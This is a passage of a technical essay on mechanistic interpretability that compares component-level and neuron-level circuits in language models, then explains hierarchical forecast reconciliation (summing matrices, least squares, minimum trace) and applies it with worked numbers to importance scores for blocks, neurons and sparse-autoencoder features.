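| Specificity gap | 0 points | 0 points | 100 points |

The component results and the neuron results describe the same computation. Setting the block to zero is the same intervention as setting all eight neurons to zero, so the levels are causally consistent even though their reuse and specificity differ. Reuse can differ because a block can contribute to every answer through different neurons for different answers.

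The real results fall between those in the two neuron columns. A few neurons passed the 50% threshold, and these were enough to make most of the circuits specific.

### Set size and shared MLP blocks

Component circuits in the Gemma models are similar partly because they draw heavily on a small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components is 24 units. Of the 24 units that EAP-IG selected, 20 to 24 were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which is a Jaccard overlap (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of at least 22/26, or 0.85. Circuits for unrelated tasks would therefore overlap heavily even if the scores ranked the MLP blocks at random. The actual overlaps between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.

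Counting explains less in the other models. Llama 3.2 3B has 700 components, including 28 MLP blocks, and 17 to 28 of the 70 components in an example's circuit are MLP blocks. But of the 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 were still MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to whatever mattered for the task, such as digits in addition and names in the task with Mary and John. These heads seem to do work that many tasks need.

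The large number of MLP blocks also makes the necessity scores harder to interpret. Li and Subramani matched the random control to the circuit in the number of units of each type. But if a circuit contains more than 13 of Gemma's 26 blocks, there aren't enough other blocks to match it. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit contains all 28 blocks, so none are left for the control. The EAP-IG necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect the damage that removing most of the model's MLP blocks would do on any task. RelP selects fewer blocks, and its component circuits have a necessity of only 0.11.

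If the overlap in MLP blocks hides task-specific components, circuits with fewer blocks should be more specific. The evidence is mixed. In the two Gemma models, the component gap was about 1 point or less with EAP-IG but over 13 points with RelP. In the Llama and Qwen models, it was close to zero with RelP too. Li and Subramani also separated the components that only one task used from those it shared with another. Ablating the unshared components for addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

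Neurons had much lower reuse than components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%. Larger neuron circuits were less specific, but at 30% the gap was still 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 points for RelP.

Differences in size also don't explain why the neuron circuits are specific. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions had about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits had about 2,600 on average. Ablating the small circuit still removed more than half of the model's accuracy on those questions, about twice as much as ablating the larger ones did.

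Neuron circuits leave out attention heads, so it would be fairer to score only MLP blocks at the component level and only the neurons in those blocks at the neuron level.

### What the threshold leaves out

In the made-up model, reuse of neurons jumped from 0% to 100% when the threshold fell from 50% to 25%. Li and Subramani tested thresholds from 50% upwards, and neuron reuse had fallen below 2% by a threshold of 75%. Components were reused much more at strict thresholds. With EAP-IG, their mean reuse was 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and 38.5% when a component had to appear in every example. Lower thresholds would raise neuron reuse, but the results would need to be compared with the reuse expected by chance.

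A high threshold works well if the model solves every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods assume this without testing it, because they average scores over a dataset and return a single circuit. If the model uses different neurons for different kinds of example, a 50% threshold can leave out all of those neurons, as in the made-up model.

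This seems to happen in the task with Mary and John. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features passed the threshold, but ablating them all left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of over 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick the name vary between examples. The threshold therefore kept the template features and removed the ones that pick the name.

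So low reuse of neurons or features doesn't show that a model lacks a consistent method. Researchers could sort the examples into groups with similar circuits and measure reuse within each group. In the made-up model, neuron reuse within each group would be 100%.

### When two methods find different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often identified different components as important, and the rank correlation between their component scores was only 0.36. Their component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which means that circuits of equal size share 37% of their units. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, which corresponds to 72% by the same conversion. The choice of method therefore affected a component circuit more than the choice of task did.

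The reverse was true for neurons. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, but circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

Some of the disagreement may come from where each method measures the gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the original and corrupted inputs, while Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradient on the corrupted input. In the network $y = n_1 n_2 n_3$, suppose all three neurons are 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. With many points along the path, EAP-IG gives each neuron a score of 1/3 in size. RelP gives each a score of 0, because the other two neurons are 0 on the corrupted input. The effect of actual patching also depends on the direction. Changing one neuron to 0 in the original run lowers the output by 1, but changing one to 1 in the corrupted run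 has no effect. Neither method's score is necessarily wrong, since they measure the gradient at different points.

The amount of overlap between two circuits doesn't show which is better or whether either is right. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with the simpler method that uses one gradient. Both methods found circuits in GPT-2 small whose components closely matched those of known circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better on many tasks. Researchers would need to compare the faithfulness of EAP-IG and RelP circuits to choose between them.

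The main contrast between components and neurons appears with both EAP-IG and RelP, and it holds when the reference value changes. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages on corrupted inputs, the specificity gap with EAP-IG was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons. With RelP, the gaps were 6.9 and 30.7. The choice of method matters much more for claims about particular heads or blocks.

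### Different connections with the same effect

Li and Subramani compared sets of units but not the connections between them, which can change even when the same components recur. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared connections in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a random sequence of words by copying what followed the same words earlier. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits.

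Circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model. The overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower when the words differed in frequency. Connections that appeared for only one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

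This is good evidence that structural differences can come from the search rather than from different mechanisms. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. But they looked only for differences between word frequencies, so the models might still treat other groups of inputs differently.

They also found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A list of components can therefore seem to explain a behaviour mainly because keeping those components also keeps many connections that the circuit doesn't specify.

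In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for dissimilar circuits for the same task. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for the Mary and John task that always preferred the right name. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues argue that a model can have several mechanisms for one task, all active in normal use.

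The experiment doesn't fully establish this. With the first circuit removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Those connections apparently either need the ones both circuits share or work properly only when much of the rest of the model is switched off. The search may show only that these subgraphs can do the task, not that the intact model uses each one separately.

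The number of possible circuits also depends on what they have to reproduce. Many circuits can pick the right name, "Mary" over "John", but fewer can match the model's probabilities for all possible next words. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when they had to pick the right name and 0.34 when they had to match all the probabilities.

### Stable algorithms with changing parts

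The parts of a circuit can also change during training while its algorithm stays much the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head took over from the main one for continuing sequences such as days of the week. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

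To see whether the algorithm changed too, they broke the task with Mary and John into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and the last group raises the score of the remaining name relative to the repeated one. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads in each role and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they didn't change dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This is fairly strong evidence for a stable algorithm on a simple task. But they looked for the same three roles at every checkpoint, so they could have missed other mechanisms.

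Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare algorithms without first describing them. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. Their score, called congruity, is 1 if the two similarities are indistinguishable and 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more.

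They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

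On the task with Mary and John, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier research, which found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in their training data and architecture, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If EAP-IG and RelP place different components outside it, they could produce different variants and different congruity scores.

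These results suggest a more direct test of whether different sets of neurons carry out the same step. For addition, researchers could choose two problems whose last digits have the same sum but whose neuron circuits differ, such as 47 + 62 and 34 + 25. If an MLP block supplies the answer's last digit, they could replace its contribution to that digit in the first problem with its contribution in the second. If the model still gives a last digit of 9, the two sets of neurons are interchangeable for that step. They should also swap in the contribution from a problem whose answer ends in a different digit, which should change the last digit the model gives. If it doesn't, the block probably isn't supplying that digit.

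## How forecasters make estimates at different levels agree

Forecasters have a standard method, called reconciliation, for adjusting forecasts that should add up but don't, and it might also work for the importance scores of a neural network. For example, an electricity supplier might forecast next week's consumption for the whole country with one model and for each region with others. The actual regional figures will sum to the national figure, but the regional forecasts usually don't sum to the national forecast, so the supplier has to reconcile them.

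The supplier could avoid the problem by forecasting only the regions and adding up the results, but it would lose information. *Forecasting hierarchies* points out that lower-level series are detailed but noisier than higher-level ones. A factory closure might be obvious in one region's data but invisible in the national data, and a slow national trend might be hard to see in any single region.

### The summing matrix and the coherent subspace

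Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025), in *Automobile demand forecasting*, illustrate reconciliation with the smallest possible case, two series and their total. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the true figures for two regions and $y_3$ is the total, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \\ y_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

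The matrix on the right is the summing matrix, $S$. It has a row for every series and a column for every bottom-level series, and each row shows which bottom-level series to add. OTexts' *The bottom-up approach* gives a larger example with five bottom-level series, two subtotals and a grand total, so its $S$ has eight rows and five columns. The entries can be numbers other than zero and one. The groups can also overlap, so a retailer could use a single matrix for totals by product and by shop.

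Base forecasts are the forecasts made separately for each series. In the example, they are 1.5 and 5.6 for the regions and 8.7 for the total. The regional forecasts sum to 7.1, which is 1.6 less than the forecast for the total.

Forecasts are coherent if they satisfy the same constraint as the true figures. The set of all coherent forecasts is the coherent subspace. We can picture three forecasts as a point in three-dimensional space, where the coherent subspace is the plane $y_3 = y_1 + y_2$. The true figures lie on this plane, but the base forecasts lie off it. Reconciliation moves the base forecasts onto the plane, and the methods differ in where on the plane they place them.

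### Bottom-up and top-down forecasts

The oldest methods use the forecasts from only one level. The bottom-up method keeps the regional forecasts and replaces the total with their sum, giving 1.5, 5.6 and 7.1. Errors in the regional forecasts can accumulate when the forecasts are added. The top-down method keeps the total and divides it among the regions, for example by their past shares. If the shares were 20% and 80%, the forecasts would be 1.74, 6.96 and 8.7. A middle-out method starts from an intermediate level, adding upwards and dividing downwards.

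We can write all these methods, and most newer ones, as

$$\tilde{y} = S G \hat{y}$$

where $\hat{y}$ contains the base forecasts and $\tilde{y}$ the reconciled ones. The matrix $G$ combines the base forecasts into new forecasts for the bottom level, and $S$ then adds those up. For the two methods above, $G$ is

$$G_{\text{bottom-up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G_{\text{top-down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

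The top-down method, unlike the bottom-up method, can change the base forecasts even when all of them are correct. For example, if the correct forecasts are 2 and 6 for the regions and 8 for the total, the top-down method would change the regional forecasts to 1.6 and 6.4. To rule this out, forecasters usually require that $SGS = S$, which means that forecasts that already add up stay the same. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) notes that this condition holds exactly when $SG$ is a projection onto the coherent subspace. The condition also ensures that if the base forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average, the reconciled forecasts are too.

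### Least squares as a projection

*Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2011) proposed using the base forecasts from every level. In its simplest form, the method finds the coherent forecasts with the smallest sum of squared changes from the base forecasts. In the example, it moves each forecast by a third of the 1.6 gap, so the regional forecasts rise to 2.033 and 6.133 and the total falls to 8.167. The squared changes sum to 0.85, compared with 2.56 if only the total moved.

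Geometrically, this is the point where a perpendicular line from the base forecasts meets the plane. The base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the truth form a triangle with a right angle at the reconciled forecasts, because the truth is also on the plane. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 = \|y - \tilde{y}\|^2 + \|\tilde{y} - \hat{y}\|^2$$

The left side is the total squared error of the base forecasts. The right side is the total squared error of the reconciled forecasts plus the squared size of the adjustment. If the true figures are 2, 6 and 8, the base forecasts have a total squared error of 0.90 and the reconciled forecasts have 0.05. The difference, 0.85, equals the squared size of the adjustment.

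The adjustment doesn't depend on the true figures, so reconciliation reduces the total squared error by 0.85 whatever they are, provided that they add up. The forecaster knows in advance how much the error will fall, but not how much will remain.

### Minimum-trace reconciliation

Least squares treats every forecast as equally reliable. If the forecast for the total is usually much less accurate than those for the regions, it should move more. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, developed a method that takes this into account:

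$$\tilde{y} = S\,(S' W^{-1} S)^{-1} S' W^{-1}\, \hat{y}$$

Here $S'$ is the transpose of $S$, and $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors. The diagonal of $W$ contains the variance of each forecast's error, and the other entries describe how the errors of different forecasts vary together. The method is called minimum trace because, among all linear methods that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, it minimises the trace of the reconciled errors' covariance matrix, which is the sum of their variances. Using the identity matrix as $W$ gives ordinary least squares.

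Suppose the three errors are uncorrelated and have variances of 4, 9 and 16.6. The formula divides the gap in proportion to these variances, which sum to 29.6. The first regional forecast therefore rises by $1.6 \times 4/29.6 = 0.22$, the second rises by 0.49, and the total falls by 0.90. The reconciled forecasts are 1.716 and 6.086 for the regions and 7.803 for the total.

*Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that minimum trace effectively uses past data to estimate how much a gap reveals about each forecast's error. In the example, the first regional forecast has on average been too low by $4/29.6$, or 0.135, for every unit by which the forecast total exceeded the sum of the regional forecasts, so the method raises it by 0.22 when the gap is 1.6. The method adjusts forecasts only in response to a gap, so it changes nothing if they already add up. If the forecasts were 3, 9 and 12 and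 the true figures were 2, 6 and 8, reconciliation would leave all three errors in place.

### Estimating W

Forecasters don't know $W$, so they estimate it from past errors, usually those of forecasts made one period ahead. The options range from simple assumptions to a full estimate of every covariance. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) lists five common ones. The last three rows below use an error covariance matrix that Nahrendorf and colleagues made up for the three-series example:

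| Choice of $W$ | Assumption about the errors | Reconciled forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity matrix | Equal variances, no correlation | 2.03, 6.13, 8.17 |
| Structural scaling | Variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series in each sum, no correlation | 1.90, 6.00, 7.90 |
| Variance scaling | Variances as in the past, no correlation | 1.72, 6.09, 7.80 |
| Full sample covariance | Variances and correlations as in the past | None, because the matrix has no inverse |
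| Shrinkage | Variances as in the past, with weaker correlations | 1.72, 6.09, 7.80 |

The fourth row has no result because the matrix can't be inverted when the error in the total always equals the sum of the regional errors, as it does here. Forecasts with such errors would always have the same gap, and unbiased ones would have no gap. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible by reducing the off-diagonal entries, here by 30%. It gives the same result as variance scaling only because of this pattern of errors. Correlations would normally change how the method divides the gap.

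The full estimate often fails with real data too. A hierarchy of 100 series has 5,050 separate variances and covariances, and the sample matrix has no inverse if there are fewer past errors than series. Shrinkage estimates typically perform best, according to *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2026). Forecasts several periods ahead are harder to reconcile because there is no standard way to estimate their covariances. Forecasters commonly assume that the whole matrix grows by a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula.

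### What reconciliation guarantees

The Pythagorean guarantee's one requirement is that the true values satisfy the constraint. Suppose the national figure includes 1.6 units of consumption on offshore platforms outside both regions. The base forecasts of 1.5, 5.6 and 8.7 could then all be exactly right, and reconciling them would make all three wrong.

The guarantee also applies only to the total error. If the true figures are 1.4, 6.9 and 8.3, least squares reduces the total squared error from 1.86 to 1.01, but the error for the first region grows from 0.1 to 0.63 because its forecast was already slightly too high and reconciliation raised it further. When $W$ is not the identity matrix, the guarantee applies to a weighted total in which errors in less reliable forecasts count for less, so the unweighted total can rise in a particular case.

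Minimum trace also has an optimality guarantee, which concerns averages over many occasions. It requires unbiased base forecasts and the correct $W$. With uncorrelated errors and the variances from the example, the average squared errors are:

| Method | First region | Second region | Total | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base forecasts | 4.0 | 9.0 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| Bottom-up | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
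| Least squares | 4.6 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| Minimum trace | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 17.0 |

Least squares makes the first region's forecasts worse on average because it lets a very unreliable total influence them too much. Minimum trace can also make a series worse on average when $W$ is estimated, though not when $W$ is correct. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) cites several case studies in which the top-level forecast became less accurate after reconciliation, which is a concern because users often care most about that level. It also cites evidence that reconciliation usually helps the least accurate base forecasts most.

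Han, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2021) point out in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* that it is often unrealistic to assume that base forecasts are unbiased. Suppose the forecasts for two regions are right on average, but the national forecast is always 1.6 too high. Least squares would reduce the national bias to 1.07 and add a bias of 0.53 to each regional forecast. The total squared error would still fall, but someone who uses only the regional forecasts would be worse off.

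### Fixing some forecasts and ignoring others

A forecaster may have good reason to leave a particular forecast unchanged, either because managers have already approved it or because it comes from a series with much more data than the others. Zhang and colleagues developed a version of reconciliation that keeps chosen forecasts fixed and adjusts the rest. If the total stays at 8.7 and the regions have equal weight, each regional forecast rises by 0.8, to 2.3 and 6.4. Fixing the total is equivalent to assuming that it has no error, so if it is wrong, the regional forecasts are adjusted to match a wrong number.

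A forecaster can fix forecasts at different levels, but not every forecast that the constraint links. In the example, fixing the total and the first region forces the second region to 7.2. If all three were fixed, the regions would still not add up to the total. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the fixed series must belong to a set from which every other series can be calculated, with no redundant series in the set. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the reconciled ones are too.

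A forecaster can instead ignore a base forecast that seems poor. If the first region's forecast of 1.5 is ignored, the region's new value is $8.7 - 5.6 = 3.1$. This is risky with only three series, because there is no other forecast to check the remaining two against. In larger hierarchies, the remaining forecasts usually still overlap enough to be checked against one another. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* presents a method that uses the forecasts' past performance to choose which ones to leave out, and changes the weights of the others. In tests that included Australian employment and tourism data, the method improved accuracy most at higher levels, at longer horizons and when some of the forecasting models were badly specified.

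Nugteren and colleagues train the forecasting models with a penalty for incoherence, so the forecasts don't have to agree exactly. The user chooses how strong the penalty is. We can also apply a soft constraint to the three-series example after the forecasts are made. If we give the remaining squared gap the same weight as each squared change, the forecasts become 1.9, 6.0 and 8.3, with a gap of 0.4. A soft constraint seems sensible when the rule it enforces is only approximately true.

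### Reconciling uncertainty

Many users need a range of likely outcomes as well as a single number, and ranges don't add up the way single forecasts do. Suppose the errors in the two regional forecasts are independent and have standard deviations of 2 and 3. The standard deviation of the error in their sum is $\sqrt{4 + 9}$, or about 3.6, which is less than the 5 you get by adding the two. Adding the upper limits of the two regional ranges would therefore give too high a limit for the total.

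Probabilistic reconciliation adjusts the whole distribution of forecasts. One approach draws many possible outcomes from the base forecasts and projects each onto the coherent subspace. Another, called conditioning, keeps only the outcomes that satisfy the constraint and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the base forecasts have a joint normal distribution, conditioning gives the same result as minimum trace.

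The reconciled ranges are narrower because each forecast uses information from the others. In the example, the variance for the total falls from 16.6 to 7.3. But *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ranges are systematically too narrow when forecasters treat an estimated $W$ as exact. The paper's method, which treats $W$ as uncertain, consistently gave better ranges than minimum trace on three tourism datasets, and its single forecasts were about as accurate.

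With the standard method, the width of the reconciled range doesn't depend on the gap, so forecasts that disagree by 16 get the same range as forecasts that disagree by 1.6. Carrara and colleagues' formula gives a wider range when the gap is larger. This is more reasonable because an unusually large gap suggests that the forecasts are less reliable than their past errors implied.

### Constraints that are not sums

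Some quantities are related by a formula other than a sum. For example, a mortality rate equals deaths divided by population. The coherent forecasts then form a curved surface instead of a plane, but a computer can still search for the point on the surface nearest to the base forecasts. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) and *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) both show that replacing the base forecasts with this point no longer guarantees a smaller error.

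Moving forecasts to the nearest point that satisfies a nonlinear constraint can make them less accurate. Suppose $y_2 = y_1^2$, and $y_1$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so $y_2$ is always 1. The separate forecasts with the lowest average squared error are 0 for $y_1$ and 1 for $y_2$. They are unbiased, but they don't satisfy the constraint, because $0^2$ is not 1. The nearest points on the curve are (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). Moving the forecasts to either point raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.75.

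Whether reconciliation is certain to help depends on which way the curve bends. A forecast of $(0, -1)$ lies below the curve, which bends away from it. Reconciliation moves this forecast to the nearest point on the curve, $(0, 0)$. Every point on the curve is closer to $(0, 0)$ than to $(0, -1)$, so the move is certain to help. The forecast of $(0, 1)$ lies inside the curve, which bends towards it, so reconciliation may not help. Nespoli and colleagues point out that the best separate forecasts tend to fall on this side, because the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average.

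Nespoli and colleagues tested reconciliation on several simulated surfaces. On bowl-shaped ones, it reduced the error in only about a third of individual cases. But the overall error, which gives large mistakes more weight, fell on eight of the nine surfaces defined by a single constraint, so the improvements must have been larger than the losses. They also estimated the probability that reconciliation would help in each case. On most surfaces, their best strategy was to reconcile only when that probability was above 50% or 60%.

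Girolimetto and colleagues report more encouraging results for ratios. In their simulations, reconciliation brought forecasts closer to the truth more than 85% of the time in most settings, and more than 79% of the time in the worst one. Ratios did better than the bowl-shaped surfaces probably because they bend less over the range tested, and because the simulated forecast of the ratio had a large error that the forecasts of the other two quantities could help correct.

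They also applied the method to deaths, population and mortality rates among American men, nationally and in nine regions. For forecasts one year ahead, reconciliation reduced the typical error in the rates by about 52%, but dividing forecast deaths by forecast population, without reconciliation, reduced it by about 50%. For forecasts up to ten years ahead, this division gave no improvement, while the best version of reconciliation reduced the error by about 8%.

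*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) extended both projection and conditioning to curved constraints. Both methods generally improved accuracy on simulated data and on Swiss population and Australian tourism ratios. Conditioning did slightly better, and it was much faster because projection has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every sampled outcome. But the paper's version of conditioning approximates the reconciled forecasts of the freely varying quantities with a normal distribution, which has a single peak, so it could not represent a case like the one above, where $y_1$ is either −1 or 1 and never close to 0.

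## Reconciling importance scores in a network

Suppose one team measures how much an MLP block contributes to a behaviour, another measures the contributions of the block's neurons, and the neurons' scores sum to less than the block's. The teams could adjust their scores until they add up, as forecasters do with regional and national forecasts. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that does this across the levels of a neural network, so the worked cases below use made-up numbers. Researchers have, however, used parts of the method on related problems.

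### Scores as base forecasts

The base forecasts would be the scores measured separately at each level, and the true figures would be the scores the same method would give with unlimited prompts and computation. Reconciliation makes sense only if these true scores add up across levels, which rules out ablation scores unless the units' effects are independent. Owen values are a better candidate because exact values always add up, while estimates may not if researchers sample orders separately for each unit.

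If the neurons' true scores sum to the block's score on every prompt, their averages over the same prompts also sum to the block's average. A gap can then appear only if researchers measured the two levels differently, for example by using different prompts, random samples or scoring methods.

For neurons within blocks, the summing matrix is simple. With two blocks of two neurons each, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \\ n_1 \\ n_2 \\ n_3 \\ n_4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} n_1 \\ n_2 \\ n_3 \\ n_4 \end{pmatrix}$$

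For pythia-1b, the matrix would have 131,072 columns, one for each neuron, and 131,088 rows. It would not include a row for the total of all 16 blocks. Part of an early block's effect passes through later blocks, so adding up the blocks' ablation scores would count that part more than once.

### A case where reconciliation helps

Suppose the two halves of a block don't interact, so their true ablation scores sum to the block's. One team ablates the whole block on 200 prompts and gets an average score of 1.0. Another team ablates the first half on 25 other prompts and the second half on 25 more, and gets 0.5 and 0.3.

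If each half's effect has a variance of 1 across prompts and the two vary independently, the block's effect has a variance of 2. Dividing by the number of prompts gives the variance of each average, which is 0.01 for the block and 0.04 for each half. The errors in these averages are uncorrelated because each effect was measured on a separate set of prompts.

| | Block | First half | Second half | Sum of the error variances |
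| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As measured | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Plain least squares | 0.933 | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.060 |
| Weighted reconciliation | 0.978 | 0.589 | 0.389 | 0.053 |

The gap of 0.2 could easily be chance, since its standard deviation is 0.3. Weighted reconciliation lowers the block's score by a ninth of the gap and raises each half's score by four ninths. Least squares moves all three scores by the same amount, which is too much for the block and raises the variance of its error from 0.010 to 0.013.

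Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, give a more intuitive way to understand the weighted result. There are two estimates of the first half's score. The direct one is 0.5, with a variance of 0.04. The indirect one is the block's score minus the second half's, or 0.7, with a variance of 0.05. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

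$$\tfrac59 \times 0.5 + \tfrac49 \times 0.7 = 0.589$$

Li and colleagues prove that minimum-trace reconciliation always combines direct and indirect estimates in the best possible proportions. In larger hierarchies, each bottom-level series has one direct estimate, plus one indirect estimate for each aggregate series.

Reconciliation reduces the variance for each half from 0.04 to 0.022. Without it, the second team would have needed 20 more ablation runs per half, on 45 prompts instead of 25, to get the same variance. Unlike forecasters, though, researchers can usually collect the missing data by running the network again. If the second team ablated both halves on the first team's 200 prompts, the variance for each half would fall to 0.005 and the gap would disappear.

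### Estimating W from repeated prompts

Researchers could estimate the error covariance matrix $W$ from the variation between prompts. If $s_i(x)$ is the score of unit $i$ on prompt $x$, and two scores are averages over the same $n$ prompts, then

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(s_i(x),\, s_j(x)\big)$$

If the two scores come from separate random samples of prompts, the entry is zero. This $W$ suits claims about average behaviour. On a single prompt, an exact ablation has no sampling error, and $W$ reflects only randomness in the scoring method, such as the choice of orders for an Owen value.

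A connection's importance score can vary widely between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the exact causal effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For a gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. With 100 prompts, an exact score whose standard deviation is half its mean would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. An approximate score whose standard deviation equals its mean would need 400 prompts to reach the same precision.

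Knowing a large block's total score barely improves the score of any one neuron in it if the neurons' errors are independent. Suppose a block has 8,192 neurons with equally uncertain scores, and the block's score is exact. Reconciliation then adjusts each neuron's score by 1/8,192 of the difference between the block's score and the sum of the neurons' scores, which reduces the variance of each neuron's error by about 0.01%.

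Reconciliation is more useful if the neurons' scores share an error, as they might if they all come from the same unusually easy prompts. If every score is too low by 0.0001, their sum is too low by 0.82, and dividing the gap equally among the scores corrects them all. Independent errors of that size would typically change the sum by only 0.009. Li and colleagues suggest an estimate of $W$ that could suit shared errors. It models each series' error as a multiple of one shared error plus a separate part, then mixes the resulting matrix with the ordinary sample covariance.

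The choice of $W$ also affects the scores of neurons that never fire. Least squares would give such a neuron a share of the gap and make it look slightly important. With weights estimated from prompts, its score would stay at zero, because a score that is zero on every prompt has no variance.

### Features and the error term

Comparing neurons with learned features requires an extra series for the error term.

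Suppose two neurons have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, two features have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, and the error term has a score of 0.3. All five scores are correct. If a researcher forgets the error term and requires the neurons and the features to have the same total, the scores seem to be off by 0.3. Least squares then makes the four correct scores wrong by lowering each neuron's score by 0.075 and raising each feature's score by 0.075.

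With the error term $e$ included, the constraint is

$$n_1 + n_2 = f_1 + f_2 + e$$

Since neither the neurons nor the features form the bottom level on their own, the researcher can treat all four as the bottom-level series and give the error term the row $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ in the summing matrix. But the researcher needs to measure the error term separately. Calculating it by subtraction would make it equal to the whole gap between the neuron and feature totals, including any mistakes in those four scores, leaving nothing to reconcile.

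Features also share neurons, but for gradient scores there is a way to keep track of the overlap. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the activation $(1, 1)$ of two neurons with two features. The first has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation of 1, and the second has the direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 0.4. The error term is $(0, 0.2)$. If the gradient of the output is 1 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, we can divide the total score both ways:

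| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Error term | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
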